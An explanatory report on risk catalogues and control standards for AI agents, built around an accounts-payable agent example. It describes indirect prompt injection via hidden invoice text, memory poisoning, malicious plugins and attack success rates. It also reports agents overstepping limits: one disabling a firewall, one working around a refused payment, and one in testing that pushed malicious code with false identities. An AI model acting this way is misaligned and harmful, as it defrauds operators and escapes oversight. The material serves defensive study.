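# Security risk catalogues and control standards for AI agents: visibility, access and isolation

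## What an AI agent is made of and where its security can fail

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as a mailbox, a database, a web browser or a shell (a program that accepts typed commands). The operator is the organisation or person that runs the agent and sets its limits.

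A chatbot that fails produces bad text, but an agent that fails can send an e-mail, alter a database or move money. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) traces this difference to three properties of agents: they act with delegated authority, they carry memories and unfinished plans from one step to the next, and they work among web pages, e-mails and documents that outsiders can write. Standards bodies, security projects and governments have published lists of these risks and of measures against them. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and partner agencies in four other countries added joint guidance on adopting agents carefully.

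A company might use an agent as its accounts-payable assistant. The assistant reads e-mail from suppliers, looks up their invoices in the company's records, pays them, keeps notes between sessions, and hands research about suppliers to a second agent. An invoice could look ordinary to a human reader but contain a sentence, in white type on the white page, asking for payment to a new account that does not belong to the supplier. Whoever planted the sentence can divert the payment without access to the company's systems if the assistant reads the invoice and follows the hidden request.

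### One turn of the loop

Agents repeat a short cycle. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the accounts-payable assistant would go through the same steps. The ordinary software around the model, which engineers often call the harness, first assembles a text containing the operator's standing instructions, a list of tools and the arguments each takes, and the task, such as "process today's invoices". This text is the model's context, and it is the only information the model has apart from what it learned in training.

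The surrounding software converts the context into tokens, numbers that stand for words and pieces of words, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, in this case to read the mailbox. Because the model cannot open the mailbox itself, it writes out the tool's name and arguments, and the software makes the call and adds the result to the end of the context. That result includes the text of the invoice. Software that extracts text from a document commonly ignores its colour, so the white sentence appears in the context like any other.

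The software then queries the model again with the longer text. The model outputs a tool call to look up the invoice number, receives the company's record of the order, and outputs another call to make a payment, with an amount and an account number. The turn ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as "Paid eleven invoices, held two". Bolin notes that a single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so a person who reads only the closing message may know very little about what happened before it.

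A model's request has no outside effect until the surrounding software acts on it. That software can include fixed code that the text of an invoice cannot change. Before a payment request reaches the bank, this code can compare the account number with the supplier's file, hold the payment for a person to approve, or refuse it.

It can, however, stay in the context for a long time. Codex begins each new prompt with the whole of the previous one, unchanged, which lets the provider reuse earlier computation. A sentence that arrived with the third invoice is therefore still in the prompt when the model processes the thirtieth. Every model has a context window, a limit on the tokens it can handle in one call, and when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. That version is derived from the same mixture of the operator's words, the supplier's words and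 the model's own.

### The parts

*Elements of agentic systems*, a reference page from Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, lists four components of a single agent: the language model, its tools, its instructions and its memory. For security purposes, the list should also include the surrounding software, because it carries out the agent's actions, and any other agents that exchange messages with the first.

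How much damage a tool can do depends on its design. A payment tool that accepts any account number is far more dangerous than one that accepts only accounts already on file, even if the same model calls both. Who wrote the tool matters too. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang et al., 2026) studied an agent that people direct through instant messages and extend with third-party plugins. It showed that a malicious plugin could silently replace a legitimate one, so that a harmless request from the user produced output the attacker chose.

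Memory is text that the agent stores in one session and loads into its context in another. An attack can therefore continue after the session in which the agent read the malicious document. Deng and colleagues planted an invented policy rule in OpenClaw's memory, and the agent kept refusing a harmless request in later sessions. Similarly, if the accounts-payable assistant writes the attacker's account number into its notes as the supplier's current bank details, paying next month's genuine invoice could send money to the attacker, even though that invoice contains no hidden text.

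A second agent gives attackers another way in. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that a compromised agent can influence others through messages, shared memory or the tasks it delegates. The research agent in the example reads the open web, so it probably takes in more text from strangers than the assistant does. That text then reaches the assistant as part of the research agent's report.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

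Older software had a version of this problem. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the surname separately, so that the database never interprets the surname as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, and it processes the operator's instructions and the supplier's invoice alike as part of that sequence.

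Developers use special markers in the context to show whether a passage comes from the system's designers, the user, the model itself or a tool, and they train models to give these roles different weight. A model should treat text from a tool as information and never as instructions. If models followed the markers, the hidden sentence in the invoice would be harmless, because it is marked as tool output.

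Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on role markers to tell where text comes from. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles and trained simple classifiers to identify the marker from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the marker's effect on that activity. The researchers then took messages that real users had written to chatbots and relabelled them as tool output. On all four models in this test, the way the text sounded outweighed its label. The classifiers still put the probability that it came from a user at 76 to 88 per cent on average, and the probability that it came from a tool never exceeded 20 per cent.

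Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in behaviour when they gave an agent web pages to summarise, each hiding a command to upload a secret file. They kept the command fixed and varied the words around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70 per cent of the time when it registered most strongly. The relation held even among wordings that claimed the same source, which partly answers the objection that some wordings are simply more persuasive and the classifier picks this up by accident. The probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, leaving larger ones to future work.

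In another experiment by the same researchers, a plain injected command succeeded 0 to 2 per cent of the time against most models and 26 per cent of the time against the smallest open model. When the researchers added invented reasoning in the style of the model's own, the rates rose to between 56 and 70 per cent. They conclude that the models had learned to recognise familiar attacks but not where text comes from. If they are right, an operator who tests an agent with well-known attacks will overestimate its security.

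David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. Ye and colleagues leave open whether better training could give models a firm internal separation between roles. The two positions differ more about future research than about what an operator should do now, and neither gives a company reason to let a payment depend on the model correctly identifying who is speaking.

This attack is called prompt injection. Someone places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the model obeys it as an instruction. When the text comes in through a document, a web page or a tool's output, security researchers call it indirect prompt injection. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. The assistant can obey the sentence in the invoice without breaking any such rule, because paying invoices is its job.

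That also shows the limit of any defence that deals only with instructions. The account number on an invoice is data that the assistant is supposed to use, so a model that ignored every instruction in a supplier's text could still copy a false number, as human clerks sometimes do.

### Borrowed authority

The planted sentence is dangerous because the assistant can do things that the sentence's author cannot. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The billing file was in the same directory.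 When a user told the compiler to write his debugging output to the billing file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

According to Hardy, the failure occurred because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. He proposed using capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each name a file and grant the right to use it. A user could then pass the compiler only tokens he already had, and he would not have had one for the billing file.

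The accounts-payable assistant is in the same position as the compiler, because it has the company's authority to pay and reads a stranger's text about whom to pay. Hardy could fix his system by changing how the compiler designated files, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises designers to assume that attacks will sometimes succeed, and to reduce how often they do and how much harm they cause. He measures that harm by the worst that could happen if the attacker controlled the agent's tools directly. For the assistant, that means every payment its payment tool permits.

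This is why least privilege is important. Under this rule, from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a program gets only the permissions its task needs. A permission is an operation on a resource that the system will carry out when that program requests it. The assistant has to pay known suppliers at known accounts, but it doesn't need to add accounts. If the payment tool rejects unknown accounts, the hidden sentence fails even when the model follows it. Saltzer and Schroeder intended the rule for accidents as much as attacks, and agents cause accidents too. Deng and colleagues describe a case with no attacker in which OpenClaw, asked for a security check, changed the firewall and stopped services, leaving the machine unreachable.

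Under least privilege, an agent can still do harm with the permissions it keeps. An assistant that may pay known suppliers can still pay one of them twice, or pay a bill for goods that never came. David C reports a stricter rule, which grew out of an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. It says that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Taken literally, this would stop an assistant that has just read a supplier's e-mail from paying anyone, because no supplier may order payments from the company's bank. To follow the rule, the company would have to separate reading invoices from paying them and decide what may pass between the two.

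Such a crossing point is a trust boundary, where text, data or requests pass from a part of the system that the operator trusts less to a part it trusts more, and where something should check them. The assistant has one where e-mail enters the context, one where a payment request reaches the payment tool, one where old notes enter a new session, and one where the research agent's report arrives. Operators cannot rely on the model alone to check incoming e-mail, for the reasons Ye and colleagues give. In practice, operators may not know where these boundaries are. Deng and colleagues call the boundary between OpenClaw's core and its plugins partially ambiguous, because the agent loads plugins without strictly checking their integrity and trusts responses from outside services.

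### Three questions for the operator

Suppose the company discovers that money has gone to the new account. The bank's record shows a valid payment under the company's authority. It may not show whether a clerk, the assistant or the research agent started the payment, or that a sentence in an invoice led to it. So the operator first needs to know whether it can see which agent acted and what that agent did. Saltzer and Schroeder held that a system should check every access to every object for authority, and that it therefore needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. An agent that uses an employee's login defeats this check because its requests appear to come from the employee.

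The operator must also ask what the agent may do: which accounts it can pay, up to what amount, on whose behalf, and when a person must approve. The company's written policy matters less than which payments the tool will actually make on request.

The supplier's text, the payment tool, the notes and the research agent's messages all share one context unless someone separates them. The separation counts as isolation only if something outside the model enforces it. An instruction telling the assistant to ignore commands in invoices does not qualify, because it is more text in the same context as the invoice.

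## Risk catalogues and control standards: what each kind of document does

The company with the accounts-payable assistant could easily find published advice on protecting it. Some of this advice describes attacks, and some sets out measures against them. A company that confuses the two can finish a careful review of its risks without changing how the assistant pays suppliers.

A risk catalogue is a published list that names and describes kinds of failure or attack. A control is a measure that prevents, limits, detects or corrects a failure. For example, fixed code that blocks payments to unknown accounts is a control. A control standard is a published set of controls, written so that an organisation can adopt them and someone else can check whether it has.

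An auditor can find that an organisation fails a standard, but not that it fails a catalogue. A catalogue entry such as "prompt injection" describes something attackers do, so an auditor cannot report that the company has failed it. A tester could show that the assistant obeys hidden text, but would then have to decide how many successful attacks are too many. A standard might require the payment tool to reject any account that is not on file, which the auditor can test by submitting a payment to an invented account. If the standard required only "appropriate" limits on payments, the auditor would again have to rely on personal judgement.

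Passing an audit means the control was in place when the auditor checked. Establishing whether it stops attacks requires a separate experiment.

A threat-modelling method is a procedure for finding how someone could attack one particular system. The company would trace the paths by which text reaches the assistant and money leaves it, and ask what could go wrong on each. Catalogues provide risks to consider in this exercise. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), issued in May, the Australian Signals Directorate, CISA and four other national cyber agencies advise organisations to base their threat models on up-to-date lists of risks. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, object that threat modelling is highly complex, especially for developers without security training.

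A maturity model grades how far an organisation's practices have developed, usually on a series of levels. The lowest level counts as a failure only if a customer or regulator requires a higher one. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, introduced a maturity framework for agent security in June 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

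A certificate is an assessor's statement that an organisation or product met a particular standard on a particular date. It can be no better than the standard and the assessor's checks. When OWASP launched its list of ten agent risks, it also announced a programme to certify organisations that put the list into practice. An assessor cannot decide whom to certify from descriptions of risk alone, so such a programme needs its own requirements.

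### OWASP's ten risks for agents

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025), the open-source community where OWASP does its work on language models, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 10 December 2025. The names below are those used at the launch by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The descriptions follow *Agentic Security*, a later presentation by the list's chair, Sotiropoulos (2026). The code ASI stands for Agentic Security Initiative, the group that wrote the list.

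- ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack: an attacker uses text that the agent reads to replace the agent's goal.
- ASI02, Tool Misuse: an agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
- ASI03, Identity & Privilege Abuse: an agent acts with authority it should not have, for example through a credential (a secret or signed token that proves identity or a right to act) inherited from another agent.
- ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities: a tool, model or outside agent that the system loads while running brings in malicious behaviour.
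- ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution: crafted text leads the agent to write or run unsafe code.
- ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning: an attacker plants false content in what the agent stores or retrieves, and it affects later behaviour.
- ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication: agents accept messages without checking their sender or content, so an attacker can forge, alter or replay them.
- ASI08, Cascading Failures: one fault or attack spreads through connected agents and does more harm as it goes.
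- ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation: an attacker takes advantage of people's trust in an agent's output to have a harmful action approved.
- ASI10, Rogue Agents: a compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and behaves like a hostile insider.

OWASP chose these ten risks through drafting, public consultation and expert review. The OWASP GenAI Security Project reports more than 100 contributors over more than a year, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of contributors and thousands of comments. The review board included people from the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

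Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe the list as a response to incidents and say the risks are not theoretical. Their announcement names an incident for six of the ten risks, but not for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or misplaced human trust. In his presentation, Sotiropoulos illustrates these four with scenarios that have no named victim. The four risks may still be real, since a company has little reason to publicise that its staff approved a fraudulent payment. But the ten entries may not all rest on equally strong evidence.

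The attack on the accounts-payable assistant falls under several of them. The hidden sentence replaces the assistant's goal with the attacker's, which is Agent Goal Hijack. The assistant sends the money with a tool it is allowed to use, which is Tool Misuse. If it copies the false account number into its notes, the attack is also Memory & Context Poisoning. If the hidden sentence had come from a web page through the research agent's report, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication would apply too.

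It is harder to decide whether the payment belongs under Identity & Privilege Abuse, and two careful analysts could classify it differently. The assistant is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and Sotiropoulos uses that term when he explains this category. But in his example, an agent accidentally inherits a powerful token from another agent, whereas the assistant pays with authority that the company gave it deliberately.

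Adding a human check brings in another category. If the assistant tells a clerk that it has verified the bank details and asks for approval of the payment, and the clerk believes it, this is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. Sotiropoulos gives almost the same example, in which a poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's checks, the assistant declares a supplier payment safe, and a finance employee approves the fraud. His example would illustrate memory poisoning equally well.

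The categories overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. "Goal hijack" refers to what the attacker changes, "memory" to where the harmful text sits, "tool misuse" to how the damage happens, and "cascading failures" to how far it spreads. A real attack usually has several of these aspects.

The six agencies divide risks into five classes (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability), which also overlap. In their example of a privilege risk, a procurement agent has broad access to e-mail, contracts and financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool in its workflow, gains the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out the actions. The compromised tool would fit just as well under structural risks, and the misleading logs under accountability.

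### Votes, incidents and what a ranking measures

OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers any software built on a large language model, whether or not it acts as an agent. The latest edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), dates from 3 August. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the risks are, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data or model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which text is stored for retrieval), and poor handling of the model's output.

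For the first time, OWASP combined practitioners' votes with a large body of incident data. The project's leaders gave the votes three-quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter, according to the software security company ReversingLabs. The collection contained 7,714 incidents, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). In simplified form:

final score = 0.75 × vote score + 0.25 × incident score

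Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one risk scores 10 out of 10 from the voters and 2 from the incidents, for a combined score of 8, while another scores 6 from the voters and 10 from the incidents, for a combined score of 7. The risk the voters rated higher still ranks first, even though the other scored much higher on incidents.

The leaders defend the weighting by arguing that the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data could wrongly override what practitioners collectively believe. They think giving data a quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry by a tier when belief and evidence are far apart, but not enough to let imperfect data rewrite the list.

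Voters ranked prompt injection first, as in earlier editions, but it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP says that teams work hard to stop injection, so few clean cases reach a public database and the count understates the danger.

OWASP's explanation for the low count is plausible, and the count might also be low because a company that lost money to a hidden instruction could report fraud without discovering the injection. But OWASP's explanation is hard to test. OWASP could take few incidents as evidence that defenders are working hard and many as evidence that the risk is serious, so either result would support ranking prompt injection first. A proper test would require knowing how many attacks people attempted against comparable systems and how many succeeded. Experiments like those of Ye and colleagues, which counted both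 attempts and successes, are better grounds for taking prompt injection seriously than its place in this ranking.

Sensitive information disclosure ranked second, with close agreement between the votes and the incident data. Misinformation was among the most frequent risks in the incident data but ranked only seventh. Excessive agency, which means giving a system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs, rose from sixth to third.

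That rise is hard to interpret. The risk may have grown, practitioners may have become more worried about it, or the new method may have ranked it higher than the old one would have. Ranks also reflect some combination of how often a failure happens, how much harm it does and how expensive it is to prevent. Unbounded consumption (letting users or attackers run up computing work without limit), for example, climbed from tenth to sixth, which OWASP attributed to the resources and costs needed to deal with it. Ranks don't show how far apart neighbouring entries are.

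A critic could therefore say that these lists measure very little. Overlapping categories make the problem worse. If analysts file each incident under one heading, the counts depend on which one they choose. If they file it under every heading that fits, a complicated attack adds more to the totals than a simple one.

The usual reply is that the lists give people a common vocabulary. When the agent list came out, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity and a member of the review board, said that it creates a "shared language" for the major risks and so makes it easier for companies to work together. Overlap does little harm for that purpose. An engineer can label the invoice attack both ASI01 and ASI06, and a colleague at another company will know roughly what happened.

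The reply holds for vocabulary, although the names have been slightly inconsistent. On launch day, the OWASP GenAI Security Project called the first risk "Agent Behavior Hijacking" in its press release, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues called it "Agent Goal Hijack". The bigger problem is that OWASP's leaders and supporters also use the order of the entries, which a vocabulary doesn't need. In a September announcement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, said that the incident data had sharpened how the project prioritises risk. In the same announcement, Bargury said that excessive agency's third place shows companies where to start.

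The accounts-payable company can best use the lists to check that it has not overlooked anything. It should base its priorities on its own system. An assistant that can pay any account in the world needs a stricter payment tool first, wherever that problem ranks in a vote.

Agreement between catalogues is also weaker evidence than it might seem. Microsoft's taxonomy of the ways agents fail cites OWASP's earlier document on agent threats, and two leaders of Microsoft's AI red team (staff who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses) sat on OWASP's review board. A risk that appears in both lists therefore doesn't count as two independent discoveries.

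ATLAS, a knowledge base kept by the US research organisation MITRE, catalogues techniques, the individual steps that attackers take against AI systems. An analyst can therefore describe an attack as a sequence of steps without having to choose one category for the whole. In May, the six agencies wrote that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 LLM list concentrate on weaknesses of language models, and that both may miss some attacks specific to agents.

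### From risks to requirements

Khoo and colleagues, two of whom work at GovTech, designed the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework to help an organisation turn a description of its agent into a list of controls. They start from capabilities, meaning actions the system can carry out by itself, such as searching the internet, running code or making payments. They prefer capabilities to tools because many products do the same job and a single tool can allow many actions. They then add the four components on GovTech's list and the design of the whole system, including its access controls and monitoring.

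An organisation builds a risk register, its reference list of what could go wrong, from these elements. Each risk must originate in a component, a design choice or a capability, and lead to at least one kind of harm, such as a data breach or fraud. It must also involve a recognised way of failing: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. Khoo and colleagues recommend keeping only risks that research or real cases support.

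One worked example from Khoo and colleagues is a research agent much like the one that helps the accounts-payable assistant. It searches the web, so it has the capability they call "Internet & Search Access". One risk of that capability is that a malicious website exposes the agent to prompt injection, which counts as manipulation by an outsider. On five-point scales, they rate this risk 4 for impact, because the harm can extend beyond the system and damage the company's reputation. They rate it 5 for likelihood, because attackers have done it in real cases and need no access to the system. The imaginary company in the example acts on risks that score at least 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, so it must address this one.

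The framework recommends that the company use three controls for the risk: guardrails that detect injected instructions, escape filtering of web content before it enters the prompt, and a structured search interface so that the agent does not have to scrape whole pages.

The framework also gives every control a level of criticality. Organisations must adopt level 0 controls as they are. They should adopt level 1 controls or meaningfully adapt them, and level 2 controls are recommendations for high-risk systems. An auditor's findings depend on the level. If escape filtering were at level 0, a company without it would fail the audit. At level 1, the auditor would have to judge whether the company's substitute was good enough. At level 2, a company with a low-risk system could leave it out.

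The research agent has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the company's threshold and lead to 17 controls. A second example, an agent that builds and deploys web applications for people who cannot program, has 48 applicable risks, of which 25 remain after the threshold is applied. More remain partly because this agent can do more, and partly because its hypothetical owner has chosen a stricter threshold.

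That freedom to choose is a weakness for outsiders who want to use the framework for audits. A company that sets a high threshold gives itself fewer duties. An auditor could find that the company had broken its own rules, but would have no basis in the framework for calling those rules too lax. Khoo and colleagues made the framework flexible on purpose, because the same failure can be trivial in one organisation and disastrous in another. They leave empirical testing of the register's risks and controls to future work. They also warn that guardrails trained on past attacks may miss new ones, as the experiments by Ye and colleagues would suggest.

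The guidance from the six agencies recommends roughly a hundred practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, and sets no levels of criticality. An auditor could quickly test some of the practices, such as denying agents write access to logs, refusing any agent missing from a trusted registry, and having a person review every request to delete audit records. Others are too vague to check, such as validating context so that the system correctly interprets intent. A company could follow the guidance closely or loosely, and its claim to have followed it would be hard to dispute either way.

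The agencies' broadest and most consequential advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Taken literally, this probably rules out an agent that pays suppliers. Yet the agencies also describe controls for high-stakes actions, with approval from several agents and a human. One way to reconcile the two is to treat these controls as a safeguard in case agents drift beyond their intended tasks, a danger the agencies mention explicitly. A company that already has a payment agent could still use the controls, but it could not claim to follow the guidance as a whole.

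The agencies also argue that organisations should handle agent security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, because agents are software and face many of the usual threats. NIST has chosen this approach. Its Special Publication (SP) 800-53 is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems, not of risks. An overlay selects controls from this catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of system. For example, an overlay for agents could specify how the existing SP 800-53 control on least privilege applies to the tools an agent may call and the tasks it passes to other agents.

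In August 2025 NIST released a concept paper proposing overlays for five uses: generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, systems of several agents, and the work of AI developers. In January 2026 it added an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2026), the project's page as updated on 20 October, still listed the single-agent and multi-agent overlays as proposed use cases, with no draft of either. An auditor therefore had no NIST overlay to check the accounts-payable assistant against.

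On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It did so because an executive order of 29 September, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", requires US federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Documents issued before the order keep their old wording, so anyone searching for NIST's work on agents needs both terms. The new term is not a claim about ability, and the project's "predictive SI" is what the January outline calls predictive AI.

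The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, in which each entry is a control. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, which is meant to extend the project's guidance towards enforcing controls while agents run.

### Status and legal force

Whether an auditor can check compliance with a document is separate from whether compliance is mandatory, since a voluntary standard can be precise and a law can be too vague to check.

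| Document | Issuer and date | Status | Unit | Can an auditor find a failure? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP GenAI Security Project, December 2025 | Published | Risk | No | None |
| Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | OWASP GenAI Security Project, August 2026 | Published | Risk | No | None |
| Careful adoption of agentic AI services | Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, May 2026 | Published | Risks and controls | For some of the practices | Advice only |
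| Agentic Risk and Capability Framework | Khoo and colleagues, 2025 | Published, with a draft register | Risks linked to controls | Yes, against thresholds the organisation sets | None of its own |
| SP 800-53 overlays for single and multiple agents | NIST, proposed August 2025 | No draft by 20 October 2026 | Control | Not yet | None yet |

The six agencies describe their guidance as general material, not legal advice, and accept no liability for losses that result from relying on it. Although NIST describes its overlays as guidelines, they may eventually carry more weight within the US government, because federal agencies already have to select controls from SP 800-53 for most of their own systems.

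A contract can still bind a private company. A large customer could require the accounts-payable company to adopt every level 0 control in the Singapore framework, and a missing control would then be a breach. A promise to "address the OWASP Top 10" would be much harder to enforce, because the two sides would first have to agree on what addressing a risk involves.

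## Attacks on agents and unauthorised acts by agents

A contract on agent security also has to specify whose conduct it covers. In nearly every case so far, the accounts-payable assistant did harm because someone outside the company had planted text for it to read. The main exception was the OpenClaw agent that made a machine unreachable during a security check its own user had requested.

These cases call for different threat models, or accounts of who or what might cause harm, what they can reach and how they would do it. If an outsider might turn the agent against its operator, the company needs to know what text strangers can put in front of the assistant and what the assistant could do after reading it. If the agent might exceed its instructions without any outsider's involvement, filtering suppliers' e-mail won't help, because there is no hostile text to find.

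OWASP's ASI10, Rogue Agents, covers both attacks on agents and unauthorised acts by agents. In Sotiropoulos's description, a rogue agent may be compromised (an attacker has gained control of it) or misaligned (it pursues goals or uses methods its operator did not intend). Either way, the company may at first see the same unexplained payment by a trusted program. ASI10 is therefore a reasonable label for the symptom but a poor guide to repairs, which depend on the cause. After a compromise, the company can look for the planted text or stolen credential and block the attacker's route in, but after a misaligned act there may be no such route to block, and other copies of the same model may be prone to the same behaviour.

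### The October 2026 practices

Three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, explicitly separated the two dangers in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published on 16 October. They wrote the ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The accounts-payable company is not the intended reader, but the agencies say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

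The practices cover five stages of incident response. To prepare, an organisation limits what its agents can reach and rehearses its response (practices 1 and 2). To detect incidents, it monitors the agents and protects the monitoring systems (3 and 4). It responds by preserving evidence and shutting down the activity (5 and 6), and recovers by checking containment before it restarts any agent (7). Finally, it reports the incident to the affected parties, the government and the public (8 to 10).

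The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task's intended scope or to ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

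In a footnote, the agencies count actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat a deliberately backdoored model, one in which somebody has hidden behaviour for later use, the same way. "Instructed" here means only that somebody directed the action, so it can include a payment directed by a thief that the company never wanted.

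A second footnote compares the new term, "control incident", with the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another organisation's computers without anyone directing it to.

### Testing the definition on payments

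If the assistant follows the hidden sentence and pays the attacker's account, the company has a fraud to report and a security incident to handle. The payment is not a control incident, whatever the amount, because an adversarial source directed it.

In a version of this example without an attacker, the company tells the assistant to pay at least 98 per cent of invoices by their due dates. Near the end of the month, the assistant pays a batch before the warehouse has confirmed delivery, in order to meet the target. The company set the target but did not direct those payments, so they look like the unauthorised financial transactions that NIST, NSA and CISA list among their examples.

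If the company never wrote down that delivery comes before payment, that rule must count as an "implicit" policy for the case to qualify. The early payments must also be "significant". Paying a reliable supplier three days early costs a little interest, while paying for goods that never arrive could cost a great deal. The agencies ask organisations to set their own severity scores and leave further work on scoring for later.

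The payment tool accepted the requests, but that does not mean the task authorised them. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that an account can have permission to use a tool without the task authorising every use of it. If a clerk had happened to spot the batch and cancelled it before the bank acted, the company would have had a near-miss.

A mixed case is harder to classify. Suppose the hidden sentence asks for payment to a new account, and the payment tool refuses because the account is not on file. The assistant then discovers that a forgotten test page lets it edit the supplier file, adds the account and pays. The main definition would exclude this event only if somebody had directed "the action", and nobody directed the edit, since the attacker did not know about the test page. Under the footnote, the event is excluded if the edit resulted from the injection,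 as it did here. The footnote is more specific, so it probably settles the classification and puts the event outside the definition. The company still has to deal with an assistant that works around a refusal.

An expert at the security company BeyondTrust objects that the distinction is hard to apply in practice, because the agent's intent is usually unknown during an incident. Investigators can see an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. The objection comes from a sponsored article, which Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises, and BeyondTrust sells identity-security products. The objection is still a good reason to contain the agent first and classify the incident later.

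Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, expects the new definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation. An insurance policy that covered only control incidents might pay for the early invoices but not for the stolen money. But the exclusion does not leave prompt injection without federal guidance. NIST plans to update its general guide to incident response. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

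### The same event from two sides

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took part, reports that the task prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope. AISI gave the agents live internet access to download tools. It also disabled the cyber classifiers, which detect and block hacking, so that it could measure the models' full ability.

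In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action in the real world. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 offered malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because AISI had deliberately given internet access to agents without classifiers.

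Under the October definition, this would be a control incident for AISI, because nobody had told the agents to attack strangers. But the code also contained a prompt injection. If the maintainer had used an AI coding assistant and it had obeyed the injection, the assistant would have been acting on instructions from an adversarial source, and the same chain of events would also have been an outside attack on the maintainer.

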